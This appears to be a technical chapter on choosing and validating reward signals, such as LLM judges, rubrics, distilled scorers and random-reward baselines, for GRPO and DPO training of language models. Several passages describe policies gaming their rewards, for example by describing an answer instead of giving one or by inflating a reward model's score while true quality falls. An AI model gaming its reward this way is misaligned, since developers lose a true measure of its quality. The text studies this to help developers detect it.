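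### One overall score from a judge

An off-the-shelf judge doesn't need references, and it can in principle detect any fault it could explain, including a wrong step in an argument, which no overlap measure can identify. A judge that reasons in writing takes more compute than a reward model, because it generates a long text for each score, while a reward model needs only one pass over the response.

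In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with reward models. They trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program can't easily check, changing only the source of the reward between runs. None of the sources had access to a reference answer. The table shows average accuracy on five competition benchmarks.

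| Source of the reward | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 35.2% |
| Athene reward model | 8B | 29.8% |
| Skywork reward model | 8B | 36.0% |
| AceMath reward model, for mathematics | 7B | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 judge | 8B | 35.7% |
| Qwen3 judge, same model as the policy | 1.7B | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 judge | 32B | 41.9% |
| GPT-OSS judge | 120B | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 judge, fine-tuned | 32B | 43.4% |

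These were public reward models, and none had been fitted to this policy's responses, so the comparison doesn't show that a judge beats a reward model built for the task. Using a judge isn't enough by itself, since the Llama judge did no better than the Skywork reward model, which has the same number of parameters. Size doesn't explain the gains either, because the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge beat every reward model despite being much smaller. The Qwen3 and GPT-OSS judges most likely did better because they could work through the mathematics before scoring.

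On open-ended requests, the result depended on how the judge scored responses. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 real user prompts, with the same model as judge. When the judge compared every pair of responses in both orders, the trained policy won 43.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, after correction for length. A policy trained with the Skywork reward model won 43.0%. When the judge scored each response separately, the policy won 40.1%. Separate scoring also did worse than Skywork on a set of hard prompts (5.3% against 6.0%), but better on creative writing (12.4% against 8.4%).

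The team in the running example also scores each response separately, using the probability of "correct". Its technical questions are closer to the mathematics problems, where separate scoring worked well, but a team that trains on advice or style has less reason to expect it to work.

### Rubrics and checklists

A judge that gives a single overall score can miss gross errors. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to translate a greeting into Spanish. When asked for one overall score, the judge gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a string of fragments in several languages. When it instead answered a short checklist written for that prompt, the correct translation scored 95 and the fragments scored 0.

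A checklist, or rubric, splits quality into items that a judge can check one at a time. If item $j$ has weight $w_j$ and $c_j$ is 1 when the response satisfies it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The formula also works with fractions, so the judge's probability of "yes" on each item could replace the 0 or 1.

The checklist items need to be specific to the prompt. To write them, Viswanathan and colleagues had models of several sizes answer each prompt, then asked a stronger model to list the ways those answers could fail. They used the checklists to choose the better of two responses to each prompt, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these choices with direct preference optimization. This method learns from a fixed set of pairs instead of scoring new responses during training, so the results may not fully carry over to GRPO.

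| Benchmark | Starting model | Skywork reward model | Judge, one score | Judge, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 36.2 | 41.5 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The checklist was the only signal in the table that improved the model on all five benchmarks. Its clearest advantage was on the first three, which test whether a model follows detailed instructions. When the same judge gave a single score instead, the model got slightly worse on all five.

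*Rubrics as Rewards* compares the two ways of judging under GRPO. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when its reward was a judge's single score from 1 to 10. Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric written without one raised this by about eight points, to 31.7% and 32.0% respectively. A rubric written using the reference answer raised it to 35.9%, about the same as physicians' own rubrics (34.8%).

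HealthBench grades by rubric, and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing. Both facts favor the rubric-trained policies. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, provides better evidence. Rubrics still beat the single score there, but by at most 7% in relative terms.

Gunjal and colleagues also found that a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt, while importance weights made little difference. Rubrics helped small judges most, so using them with a small judge could save money. They got their best overall results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score, which takes one call per response. Checking each item separately gives more control but would take about 120 calls for a group of 16 responses, given their average of 7.5 items per prompt.

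A policy will exploit whatever its checklist leaves out. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, some trained models described what an answer would cover instead of answering. The researchers fixed this by adding an item to every checklist that required a direct response without irrelevant material. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) shows a subtler trade-off in models trained to write research plans. Language-model raters preferred a policy trained on specific and generic criteria to one trained on generic criteria alone in 63% of machine-learning comparisons, but on feasibility they preferred it only 16% of the time. The specific criteria apparently led to plans that covered more requirements but were harder to carry out.

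### Fine-tuning the judge

Labels too few to train a good reward model may still improve a judge through fine-tuning, because the judge starts with most of the knowledge required. The gain is largest when the task has unusual standards. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge for the short explanations that accompany product recommendations on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. Fine-tuning raised its agreement with people about which explanations were superior from 28% to 70%. For predicted product tags, a more conventional task, agreement rose from 79% to 82%. Some of the training labels needed no human annotation, because the developers made irrelevant examples by pairing outputs with the wrong user's history.

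Aggarwal and colleagues used GRPO to fine-tune their 32-billion-parameter judge on 18,774 responses that a larger model had labeled correct or incorrect. The judge received a reward of 1 for matching the label. The policy's final accuracy was 41.9% when trained with the original judge. Fine-tuning the judge on responses from the policy about to be trained raised this to 43.4%, while using responses from other models lowered it to 41.1% or 40.4%. These differences are small for competition benchmarks, but they are consistent with the advice to label the policy's own responses. Fine-tuning a 1.7-billion-parameter judge in the same way didn't help.

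A narrowly trained judge can also make the policy much worse. Another experiment in the same work used problems with complex answers, on which the policy averaged 13.3 before training. Its score fell to 9.5 when the reward came from a public 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to compare answers with references, but rose to 31.8 when the reward came from a prompted general-purpose judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The team should therefore keep the untuned judge as a baseline and prefer the tuned one only if it does better on held-out responses from the policy.

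### Distilling the judge into a fast scorer

When an accurate judge is too slow to run on every sample, developers can have it label a large set of responses and train a reward model on those labels. *Constitutional AI* used the judge's probabilities as the labels. RecGPT-V2 used a more elaborate judge, in which separate evaluators check each aspect of quality and a final reviewer rates the response superior, average or bad.

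The developers copied the fine-tuned judge and replaced its text output with a layer that gives one number, $f(y)$. They then trained the copy to score each response above all responses with lower ratings:

$$L = -\sum_{y}\log\frac{e^{f(y)}}{e^{f(y)} + \sum_{y' \text{ rated below } y} e^{f(y')}}$$

The outer sum covers the superior and average responses. Compared with training the scorer on each response separately, this loss raised the hit rate for predicted tags from 31.2% to 32.6% and the share of explanations that people rated as high quality from 37.6% to 40.7%. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* doesn't compare either scorer with using the judge directly, so the accuracy lost in distillation is unknown.

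The scorer is as large as the judge it came from, but it is faster because one pass replaces several rounds of written evaluation. It is still a learned reward model, so it also tends to become inaccurate as the policy changes. Its advantage over the original reward model is that the judge can produce new labels, so the team can refit it during the run without waiting for staff.

### Adding a verifiable check

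Many tasks have a part that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or a response contains a required word. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hybrid verifier that runs the tests first and then has a judge model assess style, explanation or safety. The program handles details that judges often get wrong, such as counting, and confident prose can't affect its result.

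The simplest way to combine two signals is to average them. On FollowBench, rewards from checklists scored only by programs led to a score of 73.6, those scored only by a judge led to 73.8, and the average of the two led to 75.3. Chang and colleagues put BLEU and a reward model on the same scale and averaged them, and the average agreed with users more often than either did alone.

With averaging, a polished response can make up for failing the check. A gate prevents this by giving the judge's score only to responses that pass and zero to the rest. RecGPT-V2 tested both approaches on tag prediction. Adding the rewards lowered the hit rate from 29.2% before reinforcement learning to 27.4%, while gating raised it to 32.6%. Under GRPO, however, a prompt contributes nothing when every response fails the gate, so the check should be one the policy passes at least sometimes.

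Checks can also reject correct answers. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with rewards from either a rule-based program or GPT-OSS-120B, which was also given the reference answers. On problems with mostly numerical answers, the model averaged 28.7 with the program and 30.5 with the judge. When the answers were equations, matrices and similar objects, it averaged 16.3 with the program and 31.8 with the judge. A gate based on such a program would discard many correct answers before the judge scored them.

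### When to keep the reward model

Reward models remain a good choice when preference data are plentiful and match the task. In the comparison with checklists, the Skywork reward model gave the best results on both benchmarks of general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Skywork was also right on 93% of pairs in the safety category of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while the checklists were right on 71%. The researchers say the checklists are no substitute for safety training. A reward model also takes far less compute to run than a judge that writes out its reasoning.

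A reward model that works well at first still needs updating. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), GRPO against a fixed reward model kept raising the score that the reward model assigned, while the reward measured by actual execution fell by 90%. When the same reward model was refitted on real outcomes for 10% of the data, the executed reward was six times as high as with the fixed one. The refitted model also beat a version updated with a judge's labels on the same budget. A team that can observe real outcomes for even a small share of its prompts may therefore do better to update its reward model with them than to replace it with a judge.

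### What developers do now

DeepSeek has moved away from conventional reward models. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own judgments, combined by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions. Voting over six judgments raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped reward models that output a single number. Rules and test cases supply the reward for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the policy judges responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judgments and its answers.

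DeepSeek says this method gives robust scores and needs few human labels, but its description does not directly compare the method with a conventional reward model. Self-training may not work as well for small models, given the failure to improve the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. Taobao's developers, by contrast, distilled their judge into a scorer that outputs a single number. Both systems use a judge to define quality, but only DeepSeek's runs the judge during training.

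### Choosing a signal

The choice depends mostly on whether there is a reference answer, whether quality can be split into checkable criteria, how many labels exist, and whether the team can read the judge's token probabilities. Teams can usually read these probabilities from an open-weight model they run themselves, but some commercial services don't provide them. The label counts below are rough judgments, not measured thresholds.

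| Reference answer? | Checkable criteria? | Labels | Token probabilities? | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, short and exact | Not needed | A few hundred, for testing | Not needed | A program, plus a judge with the reference for answers the program can't compare |
| Yes, long | No | A few hundred, for testing | Not needed | Supervised fine-tuning, then a judge with the reference, or overlap if judging costs too much |
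| Helpful | Yes | A few hundred, for testing | Yes | A checklist, scored by the probability of "yes" on each item |
| Helpful | Yes | A few hundred, for testing | No | A checklist, scored by yes-or-no verdicts or the average of several sampled scores |
| No | No | A few hundred, for testing | Yes | A strong judge's probability of "correct" |
| No | No | A few hundred, for testing | No | The average of several scores from a strong judge, or pairwise judging |
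| No | No | Thousands, many on the policy's own responses | Either | A fine-tuned judge, if it beats the untuned one |
| Either | Either | Tens of thousands that match the task | Either | A reward model, refitted during the run |

A program that checks part of the task can serve as a gate in any of these cases, and a judge that is too slow can be distilled. Taking fewer samples from the judge can also save time. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 scores per checklist item, but averaging five kept much of the benefit and cut grading time from 92 hours to 40.

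The team in the running example has 3,000 pairs and, in most cases, no reference answers. If its staff can list what a good technical answer must contain, a checklist is the better starting point. If they can't, the team should start with an open-weight judge strong enough to solve the questions itself, and use the probability it assigns to "correct" as the reward. Either way, the team can use most of the 3,000 pairs to compare judges and prompts, and hold back a separate set for the final test.

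## Why validation accuracy does not settle which reward trains the better model

The team can now measure how often each judge, prompt and reward model picks the answer its staff preferred. This helps discard weak candidates, but it is a poor way to choose between a judge that is right on 74% of pairs and one that is right on 77%, because the more accurate of two rewards sometimes trains the worse policy.

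Validation accuracy is an average over a fixed set of responses, while training uses the differences in score among the policy's own responses to the same prompt. These responses are often more alike than the two responses in a dataset pair, and they change during training, partly because of the reward.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

Take two invented rewards that are both right on 91% of pairs of the starting policy's responses. Reward A makes its mistakes at random. Reward B ranks answers perfectly with one exception: it always prefers an answer that opens with a confident summary to one that does not, and the opening has nothing to do with quality. If a share $s$ of the responses open this way, two responses differ in their opening with probability $2s(1-s)$, and B is wrong on half of those pairs. Its accuracy is therefore

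$$1 - s(1-s)$$

which is 91% when $s$ is 10%.

A's mistakes push the policy in unrelated directions and largely cancel over many prompts, so the policy still improves, but more slowly. B's mistakes all make the policy more likely to open with a confident summary. B's accuracy falls to 75% when half of the responses open this way, but returns to 91% when 90% do, because most pairs no longer differ in their opening. By then the policy has thoroughly learned the habit, which cannot be detected from B's accuracy. A test set collected before training would not have distinguished B from A.

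Rewards can also differ in how far apart they place the responses, which pairwise accuracy ignores.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the effect of these distances on training. They define the reward variance for a prompt $x$ as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Reward variance is the spread of the reward over the responses that the policy $\pi$ is likely to write. Let $V$ be its average over the training prompts at the start of training. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is provably at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, so cutting $V$ to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the one used in training. With low variance, the gradient is small, and so are the higher derivatives that could otherwise make it grow quickly.

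A perfectly accurate reward can train a model very slowly. Suppose one reward ranks all the likely responses correctly but gives them nearly the same score, while another scores one excellent response far above the rest and ranks the others badly. Razin and colleagues prove that the inaccurate reward can raise true quality far sooner. They also prove that which of two rewards is better can depend on the starting policy, because a reward may give clearly different scores to the responses one policy tends to write but similar scores to those of another. Both proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for every response.

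Their experiments used real language models and treated a strong reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of dataset responses and the policy's own responses. They also built an artificial reward that ranked responses exactly as the true reward did but compressed the differences between their scores. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each reward. The table shows how well several measurements made before policy training correlated with the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts.

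| Measurement before training | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on the dataset's responses | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations do not suggest that accuracy is harmful, and they are partly an artifact, because the set includes a perfectly accurate reward that the researchers designed to train slowly. High variance only speeds up training toward outputs the reward scores highly. When Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models, the least accurate on a standard benchmark had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in its own score, but not in the true reward.

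The theorem applies less directly to standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores and so undoes any uniform shrinking of them. If a reward gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores, training may be slow without this division. The division enlarges the small differences, which may make training erratic if they are mostly noise.

### Ties

Dividing by the standard deviation cannot separate responses with exactly tied rewards. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures these ties with a tie rate, the share of response pairs in a group that have identical rewards, averaged over groups. In the paper's example, a judge gives eight responses the rewards 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and the six at 0.8 form 15 tied pairs, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 53.6%.

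In GRPO, each of those six responses would have an advantage of 0.47, the one at 0.6 would have −0.28, and the one at 0 would have −2.56. The update mainly steers the policy away from the response at 0 and does not favor the best of the six over the worst.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Judges checked each response against a rubric, either marking each item true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. A much larger model then graded the trained policies. Ratings led to the higher average score in 10 of 16 comparisons: 7 of 8 with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and 3 of 8 with a 3-billion-parameter judge. Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. One of the clearer differences was on a benchmark of research questions, where a policy scored 0.589 (standard deviation 0.014) with ratings and 0.557 (standard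 deviation 0.007) with true-or-false verdicts.

Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, but they did not consistently make the judge more accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against labels from three stronger models. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four combinations, yet they usually trained the better policy. With the smaller judge, ratings were more accurate in three of four combinations and usually trained a slightly worse policy. (The two accuracies are not strictly comparable, since a rating that is off by one point still counts as 90% right.)

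A high tie rate does not always harm training either. When GPT-OSS-20B gave true-or-false verdicts without first writing a critique, the tie rate for one policy on medical questions rose from 35% to 69%, and in 39% of groups every response received the same reward. Those groups contributed nothing to training, but the policy did as well on both medical tests as it had when the judge wrote critiques.

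The tie rate is even less informative for a judge's probability of "correct". These probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so the tie rate will usually be near zero whether or not the small differences between them are meaningful.

### Judges that reason before answering

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, provide the most direct comparison of a judge's accuracy with its value in training. Their task was creative writing, and their source data were pairs of Reddit stories, with votes indicating which one readers preferred. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs and served as the gold evaluator for the rest of the study.

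The gold evaluator labeled more pairs of stories, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained answer-only judges, which gave a verdict immediately, by supervised fine-tuning, and reasoning judges, which wrote out their thinking first, by GRPO. They then used each judge to train policies through online direct preference optimization (online DPO), in which the policy writes two new stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pair if the two verdicts canceled out.

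On the fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. But in training, the answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak Elo rating in seven of eight matched settings.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
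| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, or a win rate of about 67%. Five of the eight intervals are entirely above zero. The intervals reflect only the sampling of comparisons between stories, and repeating the training runs would probably widen them. Policies trained with answer-only judges also declined less after their peak, by an average of 60 points compared with 130.

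The accuracy figures and the final ratings came from the same gold evaluator, so a change of evaluator did not cause the reversal. The evaluator was fitted to human stories, however, and may be less reliable on stories from a trained policy, which may have caused the reversal.

Accuracy mattered to some extent. In a separate comparison with 4-billion-parameter policies and judges, using a trained judge instead of an off-the-shelf one raised the policy's peak Elo from 476 to 961 for answer-only judges and from 542 to 803 for reasoning judges. The reasoning judge was therefore the better source of reward when both judges were off-the-shelf, but the answer-only judge was better when both were trained. The trained reasoning judge's advantage over its off-the-shelf version also disappeared. By step 460, the policy trained with it had fallen to 501, while the policy trained with the off-the-shelf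 version was at 542.

Training raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from about 60% to 83%. Most of that improvement seems to have been useful, but the last few points were not. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of this judge during its training and used each one to train a policy. The copy from step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the copy from step 300, with 82.3%.

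They suggest a possible explanation based on the DPO gradient. Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability margin by which the policy favors the better response of a pair, measured relative to the reference model. If $\ell_{+}$ is the loss with the right label, $\ell_{-}$ the loss with the wrong one, and $\beta$ the coefficient that limits drift from the reference model, then

$$\nabla \ell_{-} - \nabla \ell_{+} = \beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

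The size and direction of $\nabla\Delta$ vary from pair to pair, so two judges with the same error rate can change the policy in different ways. Raychev and colleagues did not measure these gradients in their runs.

The study is weaker evidence that answer-only judges are better in general. The training objective changed along with the format, so supervised fine-tuning, rather than the short answers, may explain the advantage. The gold evaluator was also an answer-only judge from the same model family, Qwen3, and may share preferences with the smaller answer-only judges. When a different Qwen3 model compared stories from the policies at their peaks, it chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive. High ratings also did not guarantee variety, since 94% of the answer-only side's stories in one setting shared the same opening line.

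The result may not carry over to technical questions either. In the mathematics experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, the judges that could work through a problem before scoring trained the best policies. A team choosing a judge for technical answers should test it both with and without this reasoning step.

Raychev and colleagues credit earlier papers by Wen and colleagues and by Frick and colleagues, which first appeared in 2024, with showing that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed dataset can be a poor predictor of how well it trains a policy.

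### A pilot run for each candidate

Since accuracy, variance and tie rate are all imperfect predictors, the team should train briefly with each serious candidate reward and compare the resulting policies. Each candidate adds several training runs, so it makes sense to first use validation accuracy to cut the list to two or three.

The runs should differ only in the reward, with the same starting policy, prompts, number of responses per prompt, learning rate, KL coefficient, length limit and number of steps. Standard GRPO puts the rewards on a common scale by dividing by the standard deviation. If the team uses a variant that skips this step, it should rescale the rewards to have a similar overall spread on the starting policy's responses. Otherwise the same KL coefficient would restrain one run more than another.

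The candidates also need something to be compared with:

| Comparison | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Starting policy with the best available prompt | Measures what the team could get without training |
| Random reward | Measures the gain from training with no information about quality |
| Length reward | Checks whether a candidate adds anything to the crude proxy |
| Answer key, where one exists | Gives an approximate ceiling |

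Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning is supposed to improve a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat a strong prompting baseline, the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

The team in the running example has few reference answers, but it could write several hundred questions with short, checkable answers, such as calculations or small programs. It would then train a model on those questions with each reward, and another with the answer key as the reward. The answer key run gives only an approximate ceiling, because a less accurate reward may do better in a short run. Razin and colleagues found that, for the first couple of passes through the data, training on some of their reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from those reward models leveled off sooner.

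### Why the random floor is not zero

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* why it is worth training a model on a reward that contains no information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, using GRPO with several rewards, and tested it on the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark. The random reward was a coin flip for each response. Another reward went only to responses that matched a known wrong answer. A format reward went to any response with something in the box meant for the final answer.

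The last column of the table measures each gain $g$ from the random floor instead of from zero:

$$\frac{g_{\text{candidate}} - g_{\text{random}}}{g_{\text{key}} - g_{\text{random}}}$$

| Reward | Gain in accuracy (points) | Share of the answer key's gain | Share above the random floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 29.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Majority vote of the untrained model | 27.1 | 93% | 74% |
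| Known wrong answers | 24.1 | 83% | 35% |
| Random | 21.4 | 74% | 0% |
| Format | 13.8 | 47% | −99% |

Without the floor, a researcher could report that rewarding wrong answers achieves 83% of the benefit of rewarding right ones. The format reward, which looks moderately useful by itself, did worse than the coin-flip reward. Even the figures in the last column are unreliable, because only 7.7 points separate the floor from the ceiling. When the range is this narrow, the team needs a different test set or starting model to distinguish the candidate rewards.

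The effect depends heavily on the model. Random rewards usually left Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models no better or made them worse. In the BLEU experiments by Chang and colleagues, random rewards barely helped one Qwen model and made a smaller one worse. The floor can therefore be below the model's score before training, and the team has to measure the floor on its own policy.

### What causes the gains

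Shao and colleagues attributed the gains from random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much a token's probability can change in one round of updates, typically to 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Random updates might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code while reasoning, though it cannot run it, and its answers with code are right more often than those without. Code appeared in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after training on random rewards. Making the untrained model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%.

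*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the effect to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. The paper also found that much of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to the chat template, the fixed format that wraps each prompt. Without the template, the untrained model was already about as accurate as the trained one. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a related hypothesis that training on spurious rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

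Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, rejected clipping as the cause. In their runs it affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that it contributed at most about a seventeenth as much to the update as everything else. Accuracy often improved with clipping turned off. They also saw gains in models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family, including a strong distilled version of Llama, but not in a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model. Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. This could account for the steadier training of strong models, but it doesn't explain why they improved, because a coin-flip reward on average gives correct responses no advantage over incorrect ones.

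The most recent experiments suggest that contamination cannot be the only cause. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its development on synthetic arithmetic problems. For a copy saved at the end of general pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. For a copy saved slightly later, after the developers had begun training on more selective data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points. The later copy also gained more on average when both copies learned from the same responses and random rewards.

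Mao and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on what the starting model can already nearly do and on what the prompt asks for. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. Some runs still improved greatly if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem, but none did without it. A review of the field, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), calls the cause an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

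A candidate reward's gain over the starting policy may come partly from better use of the answer format, skills the model already had, and remembered answers. A random-reward run can produce the same kinds of gain, so subtracting its gain gives a fairer estimate of what the candidate's scores contributed. The team can use the random-reward gain as a floor without settling what caused it.

However, a coin-flip reward has a different spread and number of ties from a graded reward. The team can get a closer match by shuffling the judge's scores among the responses in each group, which keeps the same set of scores but breaks their link to quality.

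### Reading the results

One run with random rewards is not enough to estimate the baseline gain. Mao and colleagues reported an average gain of 26.8 points across eight runs, all starting from 13.5% accuracy. Four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have barely changed on average. A team that did only one run could easily have measured a baseline gain near zero or above 45 points.

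The candidates need repeated runs too. If the final scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between the averages of two sets of $k$ runs has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$$

With three runs per reward and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of one point between runs, the standard error of the difference between two rewards' mean scores is 0.8 points. The 95% margin is about 2.3 points because three runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$. A pilot of this size can identify a clearly bad reward, but it can't rank two good ones that are a point apart.

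The evaluation should use held-out prompts and a gold evaluator that is not one of the candidates. A judge from another model family can reasonably do most of the grading, but the staff should also compare answers from the finalists without knowing which policy wrote them. The follow-up by Raychev and colleagues used 80 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and about 400 would reduce it to 5.

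The team should decide in advance which training step it will compare. Picking each run's best step by its test score favors the reward whose run fluctuates more, because that run is more likely to reach a high score by chance. If the team wants to use each run's best step, it should choose that step on a separate set of prompts.

The right length for a pilot is harder to determine. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge in the study by Raychev and colleagues, the largest policy peaked around step 130, a medium-sized one around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run, at about step 460. A 100-step pilot would have missed every decline. The team could use short runs to eliminate candidates that do no better than the random or length reward, then train the best two for the full length of the final run. If no candidate clearly beats the random reward, a longer run is unlikely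 to be worthwhile until the team finds a better signal.

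## Turning a judge's label probabilities into a reward

Before a pilot run can test a judge and its prompt, the team has to decide which labels the judge may choose from, how to obtain their probabilities, and which function of those probabilities GRPO receives as the reward. These choices can change the trained policy even if the judge and its prompt stay the same.

### Reading the probabilities

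A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If the prompt ends by asking for a one-token label, the team can read the labels' probabilities at that position without generating any text. Suppose the judge puts 0.54 on "correct", 0.06 on "incorrect" and the other 0.40 on tokens that are not labels, such as "The". Renormalizing over the two labels gives

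$$p = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + P(\text{incorrect})} = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{e^{\ell_c}+e^{\ell_i}} = \frac{0.54}{0.60} = 0.9$$

where $\ell_c$ and $\ell_i$ are the two logits.

The 40% that drops out is a warning sign that the judge may have been about to start a sentence instead of giving a label. If so, the ratio between the two labels may differ from the verdict it would have reached. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trains a small model to write answers that a larger one mistakes for its own. In one test, the larger model compares two answers, and on commonsense questions only 49.6% of its calls put at least 90% of the probability on the two permitted labels. The team should record this share and reword the prompt if it is low.

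Each label should also be a single token, which is why many prompts ask for 1 or 0. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) gives the example of a score of 3.8, which a model writes as "3", then a point, then "8". The probability of the first "3" then mixes support for 3.0 with support for 3.8. Whole-number scores avoid the problem, and the team can recover the values in between from the expected score,

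$$s = \sum_k k\,P(k)$$

A judge that assigns probability 0.2 to a score of 3 and 0.8 to a score of 4 has an expected score of 3.8. If "correct" counts as 1 and "incorrect" as 0, the expected score is $p$, the probability of "correct".

Label probabilities can also come from an added layer, called a head, instead of from next-token probabilities. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses a model whose head converts the model's internal representation of the prompt into probabilities over a list of named options. The paper compares these with the next-token probabilities of the 27-billion-parameter model it was built on, using answers written by other models. A correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one about 81% of the time with the head and 71% with next-token probabilities. The head accounts for only part of this improvement, because the underlying model had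 changed too. A new head fitted to the original model closed about half of the gap in squared error. To fit its own head, a team needs labels and access to the judge's internal representations.

If the team can't access token probabilities, it can ask for the label $K$ times with random sampling switched on and use the share of "correct" verdicts. The standard error of this share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, which can be as large as 0.16 for ten samples. If two responses have true probabilities of 0.85 and 0.75, ten samples each will leave them tied or in the wrong order 39% of the time. If the judge gives the same verdict every time, the extra samples add no information.

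### The mean against the most likely score

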